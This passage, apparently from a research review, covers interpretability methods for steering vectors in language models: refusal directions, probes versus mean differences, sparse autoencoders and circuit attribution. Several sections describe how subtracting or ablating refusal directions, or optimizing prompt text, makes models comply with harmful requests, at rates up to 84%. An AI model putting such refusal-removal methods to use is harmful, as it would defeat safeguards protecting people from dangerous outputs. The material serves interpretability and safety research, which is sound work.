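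A cone can arise from a single mechanism. Suppose the model is sensitive to one direction w, and five mutually perpendicular vectors are arranged symmetrically around it. Each has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with w. To first order, adding any of them has 45% of the effect of adding w, and every other direction in the cone has a larger effect. Wollschläger and colleagues noticed that the vectors at the edges of a cone tend to lose their effect first, which is consistent with this explanation.

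Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Removing one leaves the state's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions reduced the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the state and the other unchanged at every layer.

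With a penalty for violating this condition, training still found several directions that influenced refusal more than random directions did. Each additional direction had a weaker effect, but in Gemma 2 2B, editing several together had more effect than editing one. This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are. Removing a component also has no effect unless the state has that component, so these directions are not entirely dormant. The component might still be the same on every input. To check whether inputs can change it, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized additional prompt text and found that it could greatly reduce the component along one of the directions. This shows that some text can change that component, but not that ordinary text does.

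The independence test is limited because it checks only one token position on one class of prompts, and because the loss enforces the independence that researchers then want to interpret. Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that all the directions had the same target responses, which may have kept training from finding more distinct mechanisms.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reached a similar conclusion with a method that takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search. The method fits a flexible classifier to the states for harmful and harmless requests and finds the directions along which the classifier's prediction changes fastest. It doesn't use the steered model's output. In the larger Qwen 3 models, removing several of these directions affected refusal more than removing one. Removing random directions had no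 such effect, except in the smallest model, where general damage may therefore explain some of the change.

Adding the directions gave a different result. In Qwen 3 8B, the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so on some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, and the others had little or no effect. The number of "refusal directions" depends on whether researchers remove or add them. Winninger also reran the cone search on Qwen models and found that extra directions increased the effect only modestly. Winninger leaves open how the subspaces found by the two methods are related.

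Differences between kinds of refusal could account for some of the extra directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories and reports typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs almost perpendicular. But steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Different directions may also lead to the same later computation, as *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found for refusal vectors with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42.

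### Tests that separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about two equally effective vectors v₁ and v₂.

| Test | Ignored components | Several features | Separate shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually replace v₁ with v₂ | Output stays the same throughout | Output can change along the way | Output can change along the way |
| Measure both directions on ordinary inputs | Only the shared part needs to vary | Both vary with the concept | At least one fails to vary or follows something else |
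| Try new tasks and look for side effects | Same results for both | Both follow the concept, perhaps in different contexts | Results differ or the effect disappears |

The first test changes the state to h + (1 − t)v₁ + tv₂, with t going from 0 to 1. If the difference between the vectors doesn't affect later layers, both the output probabilities and the final score should stay almost constant. This is more informative than adding v₁ − v₂ to an unsteered state, where the change might have little effect for unrelated reasons. The test can rule out components that have no effect as a concern, but it can't distinguish features from shortcuts, so the other two rows are necessary.

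Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim propose a test of whether a model treats particular directions as special. They rotate a state toward a direction at an early layer and record the angle at which a late layer's response crosses a threshold. Then they repeat the measurement for mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the amounts of each direction needed to reach the threshold together, and x₁ and y₁ are the amounts needed separately, they fit

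(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/y₁)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, mixtures work as well as the pure directions. A larger p means the model responds more strongly to the pure directions than to mixtures. Theory predicts this for features in superposition, because a network has to suppress interference without suppressing the features.

Across six models, differences of means had a p of about 2.3, compared with about 2 for random directions and principal components. Values were slightly above 2 for sparse autoencoder directions and for directions from MELBO, which optimizes vectors to have a large effect on a later layer. These differences are small, since even at p = 2.3 an equal mixture of two equally effective directions has to go only about 5% further than either alone to have the same effect. MELBO also selects directions for their strong response, which could by itself make nearby mixtures look weaker. Still, the result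 suggests that some optimized directions are more than arbitrary combinations, and researchers could run the same test on vectors trained for a behavior.

Side effects give less favorable evidence about trained vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues, who found that the angles between trained value vectors don't match the psychological circle of values, also steered a model toward each of 20 values and measured the effect on the other 19. Differences of means tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken conflicting ones. Trained vectors worked about as well on their own targets but showed almost none of this pattern. Components that the model ignores could distort the angles, but they can't change how steering affects other values, so the trained vectors must also differ from the mean differences in ways that the model responds to.

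## Checking whether the direction also predicts the concept

When two vectors steer equally well but have different side effects, it helps to know what each one measures in text that nobody has edited. A reading test checks this without steering. The researcher runs the unedited model on ordinary inputs labeled for the concept, records the state h where the vector would act, and computes a score for each input:

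s = v̂·h

The direction passes if the score separates inputs that have the concept from inputs that don't. The usual measure is again the AUROC, which here shows how well the score ranks inputs with the concept above inputs without it. A value well below 0.5 means inputs without the concept tend to score higher.

If a direction predicts the concept, that supports the claims that the model's states vary along it and that this variation tracks the concept, but not the claim that the model uses it. A state contains information that later layers don't use, and a score can follow anything that correlates with the label. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore recommends combining reading and steering as a stronger test than either alone. The combination can still mislead, because the illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network passes both tests.

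If a direction fails to predict the concept, that counts against interpreting it as a feature, because a feature has to vary with its concept. A trained vector should also predict the concept because training, to first order, turns v toward the average gradient w̄, and w̄·h has to change with the concept if the concept normally influences the model's behavior through this site. A trained vector whose score doesn't change with the concept therefore probably works in some other way, unless noise from unrelated properties of the text is hiding the signal.

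### Why the best classifier differs from the difference of means

The standard account of this problem is a brain imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In its example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for the weights that extract a signal and "pattern" for the way the signal appears in the data.

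Their two-dimensional example shows how far apart the two can be. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the difference of means is (3, 0). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. With Σ as the matrix of these values, the best linear classifier has the weights

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (7.1, 14.3) ∝ (1, 2)

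The second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first, although its average is the same in both classes. Noise that raises the first coordinate tends to lower the second, so adding them cancels some of the noise. The variance of h₁ + 2h₂ is 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42, while the class means stay 3 apart. The discriminability d′, the distance between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation, rises from 3.0 to 4.6. With normally distributed noise, the error rate falls from about 7% to 1%.

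The effect of steering depends on what the later layers compute from the state. In the table, we assume they use either h₁ alone or the same sum as the classifier. The natural difference between the classes has an effect of 3 in both cases.

| Vector added | Effect if later layers use h₁ | Effect if they use h₁ + 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier direction at the same length, (1.34, 2.68) | 1.34 | 6.71 |
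| Classifier direction scaled to raise the classifier's score by 3, (0.6, 1.2) | 0.6 | 3 |

The difference of means reproduces the natural effect in both cases, while the classifier direction's effect can be much weaker or much stronger. At a length of 3, the classifier direction also moves the second coordinate by about seven standard deviations, far outside the range of natural states.

Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying a filter by Σ, the covariance of all the data, gives the corresponding pattern. In this example the product is (2.67, 0), which points along the difference of means. The reverse operation, multiplying a steering vector by Σ⁻¹ before the reading test, is meant to correct for correlated noise that may be hiding the vector's signal, but it can also give a good score to a direction that has no signal. The vector (0, 1) has an AUROC of 0.5, while the corrected version,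 proportional to (0.30, 1.02), has an AUROC of 0.99 because it includes the first coordinate. A good score that appears only after the correction is therefore inconclusive.

### Probes and mean differences in language models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied the same reasoning to language models. They computed directions for truth from simple statements about topics such as which country a city is in. They then added or subtracted each direction while LLaMA-2 models classified statements about the translations of Spanish words as true or false. An effect of 1 means the model classified false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true statements, or the reverse. The "likely text" below is nonfactual and ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable.

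| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on city statements | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means on city statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Probe on likely text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Difference of means on likely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means on city statements had several times the effect of the probe, although the two classified the translations about equally well. But the comparison favors the difference of means because of how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They scaled each one until its own probe would count the average false statement as the average true one, as in the last row of the worked example. The probe's vector is therefore as long as the difference of means multiplied by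 the cosine of the angle between them. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between their effects nearly disappeared.

The directions from likely text show why a direction that steers a model should also be tested on whether it predicts the concept. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance at recognizing truth in some datasets, particularly where true statements were improbable. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Yet steering with the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 0.70 on the translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. A direction for probable text may have looked like a direction for truth there, and testing it on negated statements would show the difference.

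Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed the problem of unequal strength. They compared a whole family of directions between the classifier and the difference of means:

v(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A small λ corrects strongly for correlated noise, and a large λ gives the difference of means. The strength of each direction was adjusted so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for predicting truthfulness or sentiment was never the best for steering. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best predicting direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but the gain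 shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

If later layers extracted these concepts the way the best classifier does, the classifier direction would have a larger first-order effect than any other direction of the same length. The result suggests that later layers usually don't, although the comparison was made at equal side effects rather than equal lengths.

Probe directions can still steer a model's responses. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a judge compared pairs of responses and chose the one steered toward the intended concept 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the concept. The effect grew with steering strength in 30 of 32 cases.

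### Directions that fail in a new context

A direction can predict a concept perfectly on one set of inputs and fail on another. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues distinguish two causes in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026). The direction may pick up an artifact that correlates with the concept in the training data, such as prompt style. Or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts, so no single direction captures all of it.

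Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns one shared direction w₀ and, for each context z, a perpendicular direction r_z. All have length one. The method trains them together to predict the label:

p(concept | h, z) = σ(w₀·h + r_z·h + b)

The shared part can be used alone when the context is unknown. An optional penalty discourages the shared part from working much better in some contexts than in others.

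To test the method, Karlekar and colleagues used training data in which the label was correlated with an irrelevant context. In the grammar task, the label was whether the subject was plural, and the context was whether it included a relative clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". During training, 95% of plural subjects had such a clause and 95% of singular subjects didn't. In the refusal task, 95% of harmful requests used role-play or similar disguises, and 95% of harmless requests were direct. The test sets kept, removed or reversed this correlation. A direction that detects only the context would score 95%, 50% and 5% on them, respectively.

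Each cell below gives the accuracy, then a steering ratio. After steering toward the opposite continuation, the ratio is the original continuation's typical probability per token divided by the opposite continuation's. Lower is better, and a ratio below 1 means the model now assigns a higher typical probability per token to the opposite continuation.

| Direction | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
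|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar, GPT-2, layer 10** | | | |
| Difference of means | 93.3% / 1.68 | 50.0% / 0.72 | 6.0% / 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% / 19.2 | 56.6% / 22.3 | 19.2% / 27.8 |
| CARE, shared part | 99.4% / 7.00 | 90.9% / 8.91 | 84.5% / 11.2 |
| CARE, both parts | 99.7% / 1.90 | 92.0% / 2.22 | 85.9% / 3.71 |
| **Refusal, Gemma-2B, layer 10** | | | |
| Difference of means | 94.7% / 0.007 | 69.3% / 0.012 | 44.0% / 0.044 |
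| Logistic regression | 94.5% / 0.25 | 70.8% / 0.33 | 46.5% / 0.81 |
| CARE, shared part | 91.0% / 0.011 | 86.8% / 0.008 | 81.5% / 0.010 |
| CARE, both parts | 96.7% / 0.013 | 70.4% / 0.007 | 43.4% / 0.006 |

In the grammar task, the difference of means had almost exactly the same accuracy as a detector for relative clauses, but it steered better than CARE on all three test sets. CARE's shared part predicted number well but did not reverse the model's preference. In the refusal task, the shared part both predicted the concept well and reversed the preference. Across 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test set, a version of CARE had significantly the highest accuracy in 28 and the lowest steering ratio in 19. The difference of means had the lowest ratio in the other 11. CARE is not a complete solution, though, because in Qwen2.5-7B the shared part's accuracy on the reversed refusal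 set was only 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another.

The shared part also transferred to new data. On WildGuard, a separate collection of safe and unsafe prompts, the shared part was 79.7% accurate in Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best method outside CARE. On toxic statements about groups absent from training, it was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 cases.

It is less clear why CARE works. Karlekar and colleagues retrained it on the grammar task after randomly flipping half of the context labels, so the labels carried no information about context. In GPT-2, the shared part then scored 88.0% on the reversed set, compared with 83.5% with correct labels in the same experiment. Logistic regression had scored 19.2%. CARE's advantage here can't come from information about context, so it must come from some other part of the training, perhaps the fixed length of the directions.

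The context-specific parts do depend on the labels, and researchers can use them to tell the two causes of failure apart. After training, the researcher gives each input the r_z of the wrong context and measures how much accuracy drops. On artificial data built from GPT-2's states, the drop was near zero when only the shared direction carried the concept, and large when the contexts had conflicting concept directions.

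Karlekar and colleagues also tested a refusal direction from earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who computed many mean differences and kept the one with the largest effect on behavior, so it is a simple case of an optimized direction. In Gemma-2B its steering ratios were 0.029, 0.013 and 0.009, and its accuracies were 50.0%, 49.3% and 50.0%. On the set with no correlation, steering with it made the model answer 78% of direct harmful requests and refuse 79% of direct harmless ones.

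This accuracy is weak evidence that the direction controls refusal without predicting it. A classifier with a badly set threshold can put every prompt in the same class and get 50%, even if its scores rank the prompts correctly. An AUROC would have shown whether they do. The labels also mark harmful requests, not refusals. A refusal direction should give a low score to a harmful role-play prompt that the model would answer, and these labels would count that as an error.

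### Whether separation predicts steering success

If reading and steering depend on the same representation, concepts that a model's states separate clearly should be easier to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this for differences of means in six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

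SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of class + plus total variance of class −)

Steering success here is the slope of the answers' logit difference against the steering factor. Its correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 0.76 overall and 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer left the correlation at 0.74. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. This suggests that SNR predicts steering success because the difference of means is closer to the feature direction when SNR is high.

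Some of the correlation may come from how the two quantities are measured. If researchers add the difference of means at its natural length, a longer vector gives both a steeper slope and a larger SNR numerator, which is the vector's squared length. Bhattarai and Alhanai leave open whether the result extends to vectors found by optimization.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures separation by d′, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Across 36 datasets in Llama-2-7b-chat, those with a higher d′ along the difference of means tended to have larger steering effects and a smaller share of prompts that steering moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50%.

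On datasets that were hard to steer, the classes overlapped along the difference of means but were fully separate along the best classifier direction. This could mean that the model encodes the behavior in a way that one added vector can't reach. But the separation is weak evidence for this, because the classifier was fitted to the same 1,000 states it separated. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels.

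Other work found a weaker link between reading and steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct, including a probe for success, a difference of means and three trained edits. None consistently improved success on new questions, though the evaluations were small. In their study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, Nguyen and colleagues also found that probe accuracy did not track the steering effect.

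*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch. It studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's antonym. These vectors worked even in cases where the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state, couldn't recover the right answer at any layer. A small trained network recovered the answer in 5 of 10 such cases, and none of the decoders recovered it in the other 5.

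Clear separation along a difference of means is a useful sign that steering with it will work. But a large steering effect from a trained vector is weak evidence of what the vector's score will predict, so a researcher has to measure that directly.

### A procedure for the reading test

1. Collect labeled inputs in several contexts, with and without the concept in each. Include contexts absent from the vector's training data, and at least one where the likely shortcut and the concept disagree. For a vector meant to increase agreement, use questions to which "Yes" is a criticism. If the target is a behavior, label each input by what the unedited model does.
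2. Compute v̂·h at the layer and token positions where the vector acts. Report the AUROC separately for each context, because pooling can hide a direction that detects only the context.
3. Shuffle the labels within each context and repeat the analysis several hundred times, including any choice of layer, position or sign. With 100 inputs per class and no such choices, about 95% of shuffled AUROCs fall between 0.42 and 0.58. If the comparison includes a probe, retrain it on shuffled training labels and score it on separate inputs.
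4. Repeat the test with random directions, and if possible with vectors trained in the same way toward unrelated targets. When the classes are far apart, even random directions separate them. If both classes have the same covariance, the typical d′ of a random direction is about √(2·SNR). An SNR of 0.5 gives a d′ of 1, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 after choosing the better sign.
5. Count the test as passed only if the AUROC exceeds both controls in every context. If it is at chance everywhere, don't call the vector a feature for the concept, however strongly it steers. If it is high in some contexts and below 0.5 in others, the score probably follows a correlated property, which sparse autoencoder features may help to identify.

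## Tracing the effect to features and components inside the model

When a vector steers well but fails the reading test, attribution methods can help show how it works. They trace its effect to output words, to sparse autoencoder features, or to individual attention heads and MLPs. The methods range from one matrix multiplication to many runs of the steered model, so it makes sense to start with those that need the least compute.

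### Reading the vector as words

The logit lens scores each token t by uₜ·v, where v is the steering vector and uₜ is the token's row of the output matrix. The researcher then looks at the highest-scoring tokens. The scores cover only the direct path, on which the residual stream carries v unchanged to the output, and leave out everything that later layers do with v.

A list of meaningless tokens is therefore weak evidence that a vector is meaningless. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha trained a refusal vector for Gemma 2 2B by maximizing the likelihood of refusals and compliant answers. Its top tokens include "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet". Yet subtracting the vector raised the model's compliance with harmful requests in a test set from 0% to 84%. The top tokens of their difference-of-means vector for Llama 3.2 3B were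 just as unreadable, so training isn't the only cause of unreadable tokens.

Readable tokens can also mislead. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a logit-lens measure correlates with steering success at 0.63 to 0.92 across layers and 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts, because a successful direction gives high weight to the target token. But a vector that merely promotes the word "Yes" would score high for the same reason. Researchers have traced some vectors trained with reinforcement learning to single words.

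One way to separate a word from a concept is to change which word expresses the concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) did this for function vectors by keeping the model's task the same but remapping its answer labels. The unedited models followed the new mapping, but the steering effect did not reverse with it, and part of the effect stayed attached to the original word. For a vector meant to increase agreement, the equivalent test would be to tell the model to answer "Yes" when it disagrees.

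Shih and colleagues also tested how long the effect depends on the vector itself by adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the whole effect came through the direct path, subtracting the vector anywhere before the output would remove the effect. Subtracting it early eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect remained when they subtracted the vector late, but only at depths where unrelated vectors of the same length had also begun to affect the answer.

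### Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems to offer a better vocabulary than output tokens, since many of its features correspond to concepts. Its encoder turns a state h into feature strengths

f(h) = σ(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned weights and biases, and σ sets negative values to zero. The obvious way to interpret a steering vector is to put v in place of h. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this fails. Their main example was a difference of means for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

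The vector is much shorter than the states on which the SAE was trained, so the bias b overwhelms Wv. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by decomposing a vector of zeros, which contains no features. Four of the five strongest features in that decomposition were also among the five strongest for the corrigibility vector, with similar values. The top one, feature 4888, had a strength of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, so its strength mostly reflects the encoder's bias and is poor evidence about corrigibility.

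Making the vector longer doesn't help. Natural states share a large default component whatever the text, and on average it is strongly negative along feature 4888. The SAE has learned a bias of 86.20 to cancel it. Taking a difference of means subtracts this component out, and scaling the result can't restore it.

The third problem is that σ sets every negative value to zero, although a difference between two classes should have positive values for some features and negative values for others. Among features active on either class of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative class. Omitting a negative feature can also make a different feature appear positive. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either class, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. Moving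 one unit away from feature 14004 therefore means moving 0.82 units toward feature 3517, and the SAE included feature 3517 as part of the vector.

All three problems can affect an optimized vector, which also lacks the default component and can point away from features. Optimized vectors also raise a problem that Mayne and colleagues did not need to consider. An SAE learns its dictionary from natural states, so it is unlikely to include a dormant direction. If training has put an important part of v along such a direction, the SAE will either drop that part or describe it with features that happen to overlap with it.

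### Remedies, and what they do for trained vectors

Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the states for the two classes separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. This gives the SAE only natural states and allows negative differences. The method can't be applied directly to an optimized vector, because no pair of natural states produced it. A researcher could instead take many ordinary states h and compare the SAE's output on h with its output on h + αv. That would restore the default component, but h + αv may itself be far from anything the SAE was trained on.

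Other methods change the SAE. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) keep the feature strengths with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. One of their features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better reconstruction than a standard SAE in four language models, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found worse reconstruction on Pythia-160M. Allowing negative strengths doesn't fix the missing default component either.

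Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a small SAE on differences between states, so steering vectors are its normal input. With only 16 features, it split a difference of means for unsafe responses into directions for topics such as hacking and explosives. It also produced directions for calling a request illegal, which work against compliance. Removing one of these from the difference of means raised a score for harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352 at layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.006 to 0.008 at layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE needed thousands of differences between individual states to train on, whereas training a steering vector on outputs produces a single vector.

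A different approach keeps the ordinary dictionary but searches for better feature strengths. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, did this for task vectors, another name for function vectors. They started from the SAE's own decomposition and adjusted the strengths θ to minimize

task loss when steering with the reconstructed vector + λ Σ|θᵢ|

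The second term removes features that contribute little. The method eliminated 50% to 80% of the active features while preserving the effect. But no term in the loss keeps the result close to the original vector, so the method finds a new optimized vector that has the same effect but could work differently from the original.

Their result is convincing because, on ordinary text, the remaining features became active just before the model completed the relevant task. For example, a feature for antonyms was active on "and" in "hot and cold". On prompts that demonstrate a task with examples such as "hot → cold", 89.8% of these features' activity fell on the arrows, where the model has to apply the task. Checking when features become active would be equally useful for the features of a trained steering vector.

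Some methods avoid the decomposition problem by training the vector in SAE coordinates from the start. *YaPO* (2026) applies the BiPO objective to feature strengths, and *SAE-SSV* (2025) trains only a small selected set of them, with penalties for incoherent text and for using many features. These methods produce a list of features that explains the new vector, but not one that a researcher already has. The model may also never produce the listed combination of features.

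For an existing trained vector, the more useful question may be how much the features leave out. Suppose a sparse set of them, with positive or negative strengths, reconstructs part of v:

v = v_features + e

The researcher steers with v_features and with e separately, without rescaling either one. If most of the effect comes from e, the features don't explain the vector, even if they have convincing names. The set of features has to be small, because a dictionary with more directions than the state has dimensions can usually reproduce any vector exactly.

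### Three refusal vectors and one circuit

Circuit attribution treats the model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs and searches for the connections through which the edit changes the output, without needing a dictionary. Cheng and colleagues adapted it to steering in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In the first two models, they compared three refusal vectors at the same layer: a difference of means, a vector from likelihood training, and one from the preference objective RePS.

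Attribution usually compares runs on two different inputs. Here both runs have the same text, and only one has the steering vector. In principle, a researcher could copy each connection's value from the steered run into the unsteered run and measure how far the output moves toward the steered answer. The Qwen model has 195,865 connections after the steering layer, so Cheng and colleagues used a gradient approximation. For a connection from component a to component b, the score is

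(a_steered − a_unsteered) · average gradient of m with respect to b's input

They averaged the gradient over ten steering strengths between zero and full strength. The measure m is the logit of the steered model's next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's next token.

To cover whole responses, the researchers fed the steered response back in one token at a time and computed a score at each position, skipping those where the steered and unsteered models would choose the same token. They also fed in the unsteered response and scored the shift back toward it. The data included harmful requests that steering made the models answer and harmless ones that it made them refuse.

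A circuit consists of the highest-scoring connections that link the steering layer to the output. To test one, Cheng and colleagues steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(unsteered)) / (m(fully steered) − m(unsteered))

Circuits for the difference of means reached 85% faithfulness with 8% to 11% of the connections, and the remaining connections had almost no effect on their own.

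The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90%, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. When Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector through a circuit found for another, most of the effect remained. Random circuits with twice as many connections had less than 10% faithfulness. The low cosine similarities between the vectors (0.10 to 0.42) therefore don't imply that they act through separate parts of the model.

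### How the vector passes through attention

An attention head uses queries and keys to compute a weight for each earlier token. It then uses these weights to add up the tokens' values, which contain the information the head passes on. Cheng and colleagues tested which part matters by interfering with each one while steering with the difference of means.

| Interference with the steered run | Average loss of steering effect |
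|---|---|
| Hold attention weights at their unsteered values | 8.83% |
| Hold attention values at their unsteered values | 64.00% |
| Remove only the vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.00% |
| Remove only the vector's direct input to MLPs | 45.17% |

The small effect of the attention weights seems to conflict with the results of Tanyel and Ayvaz, who traced most of the excess effect of trained DAS directions to changes in attention. A likely reason for the difference is where the edits apply. A swap changes one token position, so its effect depends on how much attention that position receives. Steering adds v everywhere. Ignoring rescaling, with Aᵢⱼ as the weight that position i gives to position j and W as the matrix that turns states into the head's output,

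Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (hⱼ + v)W = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ hⱼW + vW

because the weights add up to 1. The head passes on vW whatever it attends to. The frozen-attention test also covered only the difference of means. For the trained vectors the evidence is less direct: in Gemma, at most 1% of the 100 most important connections led to queries or keys, and in Llama about 8% to 11% of the top 1,000 did.

Applying the logit lens to vW for individual heads produced readable words even when its output for v itself was unreadable. In Gemma, one head gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety" for the likelihood-trained vector and similar words for the other two vectors. Another head gave words about harm for the difference of means and the preference-trained vector, but not for the likelihood-trained one.

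These words need a control, because Cheng and colleagues picked them from the top 20 for each head. For one head, they show "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full list also includes "ciudad", "riffe" and "jButton". A head that often writes words about prohibition might do so even when given a random vector. Sending random vectors of the same length through the same heads would show how much of the meaning comes from v.

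### A few coordinates are enough for part of the effect

Cheng and colleagues also used the gradients to make each vector sparse. They averaged the gradient for each coordinate of the state and set v to zero wherever the average was small. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their coordinates removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Removing the smallest coordinates of v instead worked up to about 80%, so much of the sparsity depends little on the gradient method.

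The most extreme case keeps only 9 of the 3,072 coordinates of Llama's difference of means. Subtracting this vector made the model comply with 83% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 87% for the full vector. But with the nine-coordinate vector added, the model still answered 95.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3% when Cheng and colleagues added the full vector. This suggests that suppressing and inducing refusal depend on partly different mechanisms.

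The remaining coordinates overlapped between the three vectors far more than chance predicts, and Cheng and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a shared subspace. But the method selects coordinates by gradient, which mostly reflects how sensitive the model is at that layer. Even vectors with unrelated values could end up with the same coordinates, because v affects the selection only by changing the states at which the gradients are computed.

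### When gradients give the wrong explanation

The gradient scores use states partway between the unsteered and the steered state. If steering takes the model off-manifold, many of these are states that no text produces. A small example shows the consequences. Let the output be

z = x + 4·ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose that ordinary inputs keep x between 0 and 1. The second term is then a hidden pathway, since it is zero on every natural state. An edit moves x from 0 to 2.

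| Gradient used | Effect assigned to x | Effect assigned to the hidden pathway |
|---|---|---|
| At the unsteered state | 2 | 0 |
| At the steered state | 2 | 8 |
| Averaged over the path | 2 | 4 |
| Actual effect | 2 | 4 |

The averaged gradient is correct but misleading about the unedited model, because it assigns two thirds of the effect to a unit that ordinary inputs never activate. A researcher who called the result "the refusal circuit" would rank this unit first.

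The scores for individual connections can also be wrong about the steered run. Each score multiplies a component's total change by the average gradient, even if the component changes at points on the path where the output isn't sensitive to it. Suppose a component stays at 0 until the edit reaches half strength and then rises to 1, while the output is sensitive to it only during the first half, with a gradient of 4. The average gradient is 2, so the score is 1 × 2 = 2. But removing the component from the steered run changes nothing, and copying its steered value into the unsteered run changes the output by 4. Copying the value combines one steered component with an otherwise unsteered model, which neither run would produce.

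Cheng and colleagues' faithfulness tests limit this concern because they run the model instead of relying on gradients. Errors in the scores could change which connections enter a circuit and how much the circuits overlap, but such errors couldn't make a circuit found for one vector transmit another vector's steering effect. The faithfulness tests also mix steered and unsteered values, however, and measure the steered model's behavior, so they don't show that the circuit operates on ordinary inputs.

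### Whether ordinary refusals use the same circuit

A shared circuit is good evidence that the three vectors work through the same mechanism after the steering layer, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses this mechanism to refuse. A component that matters for ordinary refusals scores zero if steering doesn't change it, and a component that matters only under steering can score high.

The way Cheng and colleagues trained the vectors makes some sharing likely. They generated examples of compliance with harmful requests by steering the model with the difference of means, so both trained vectors were trained partly on text produced by the vector they were later compared with. The random circuits are also a weak control. A vector that makes the model answer in French, added at the same layer, might use many of the same connections because those connections carry any edit to the output.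 If its circuit overlapped with the refusal circuits by 80%, a 90% overlap among the refusal circuits would mean much less.

Some of the scores do involve natural refusals. They measure whether restoring a connection to its unsteered value makes the model refuse a harmful request again. A high score shows that steering suppressed refusal through that connection, but the connection may not normally carry information about harm. Steering might instead have disturbed something that is the same on every input and that later layers need to produce a refusal.

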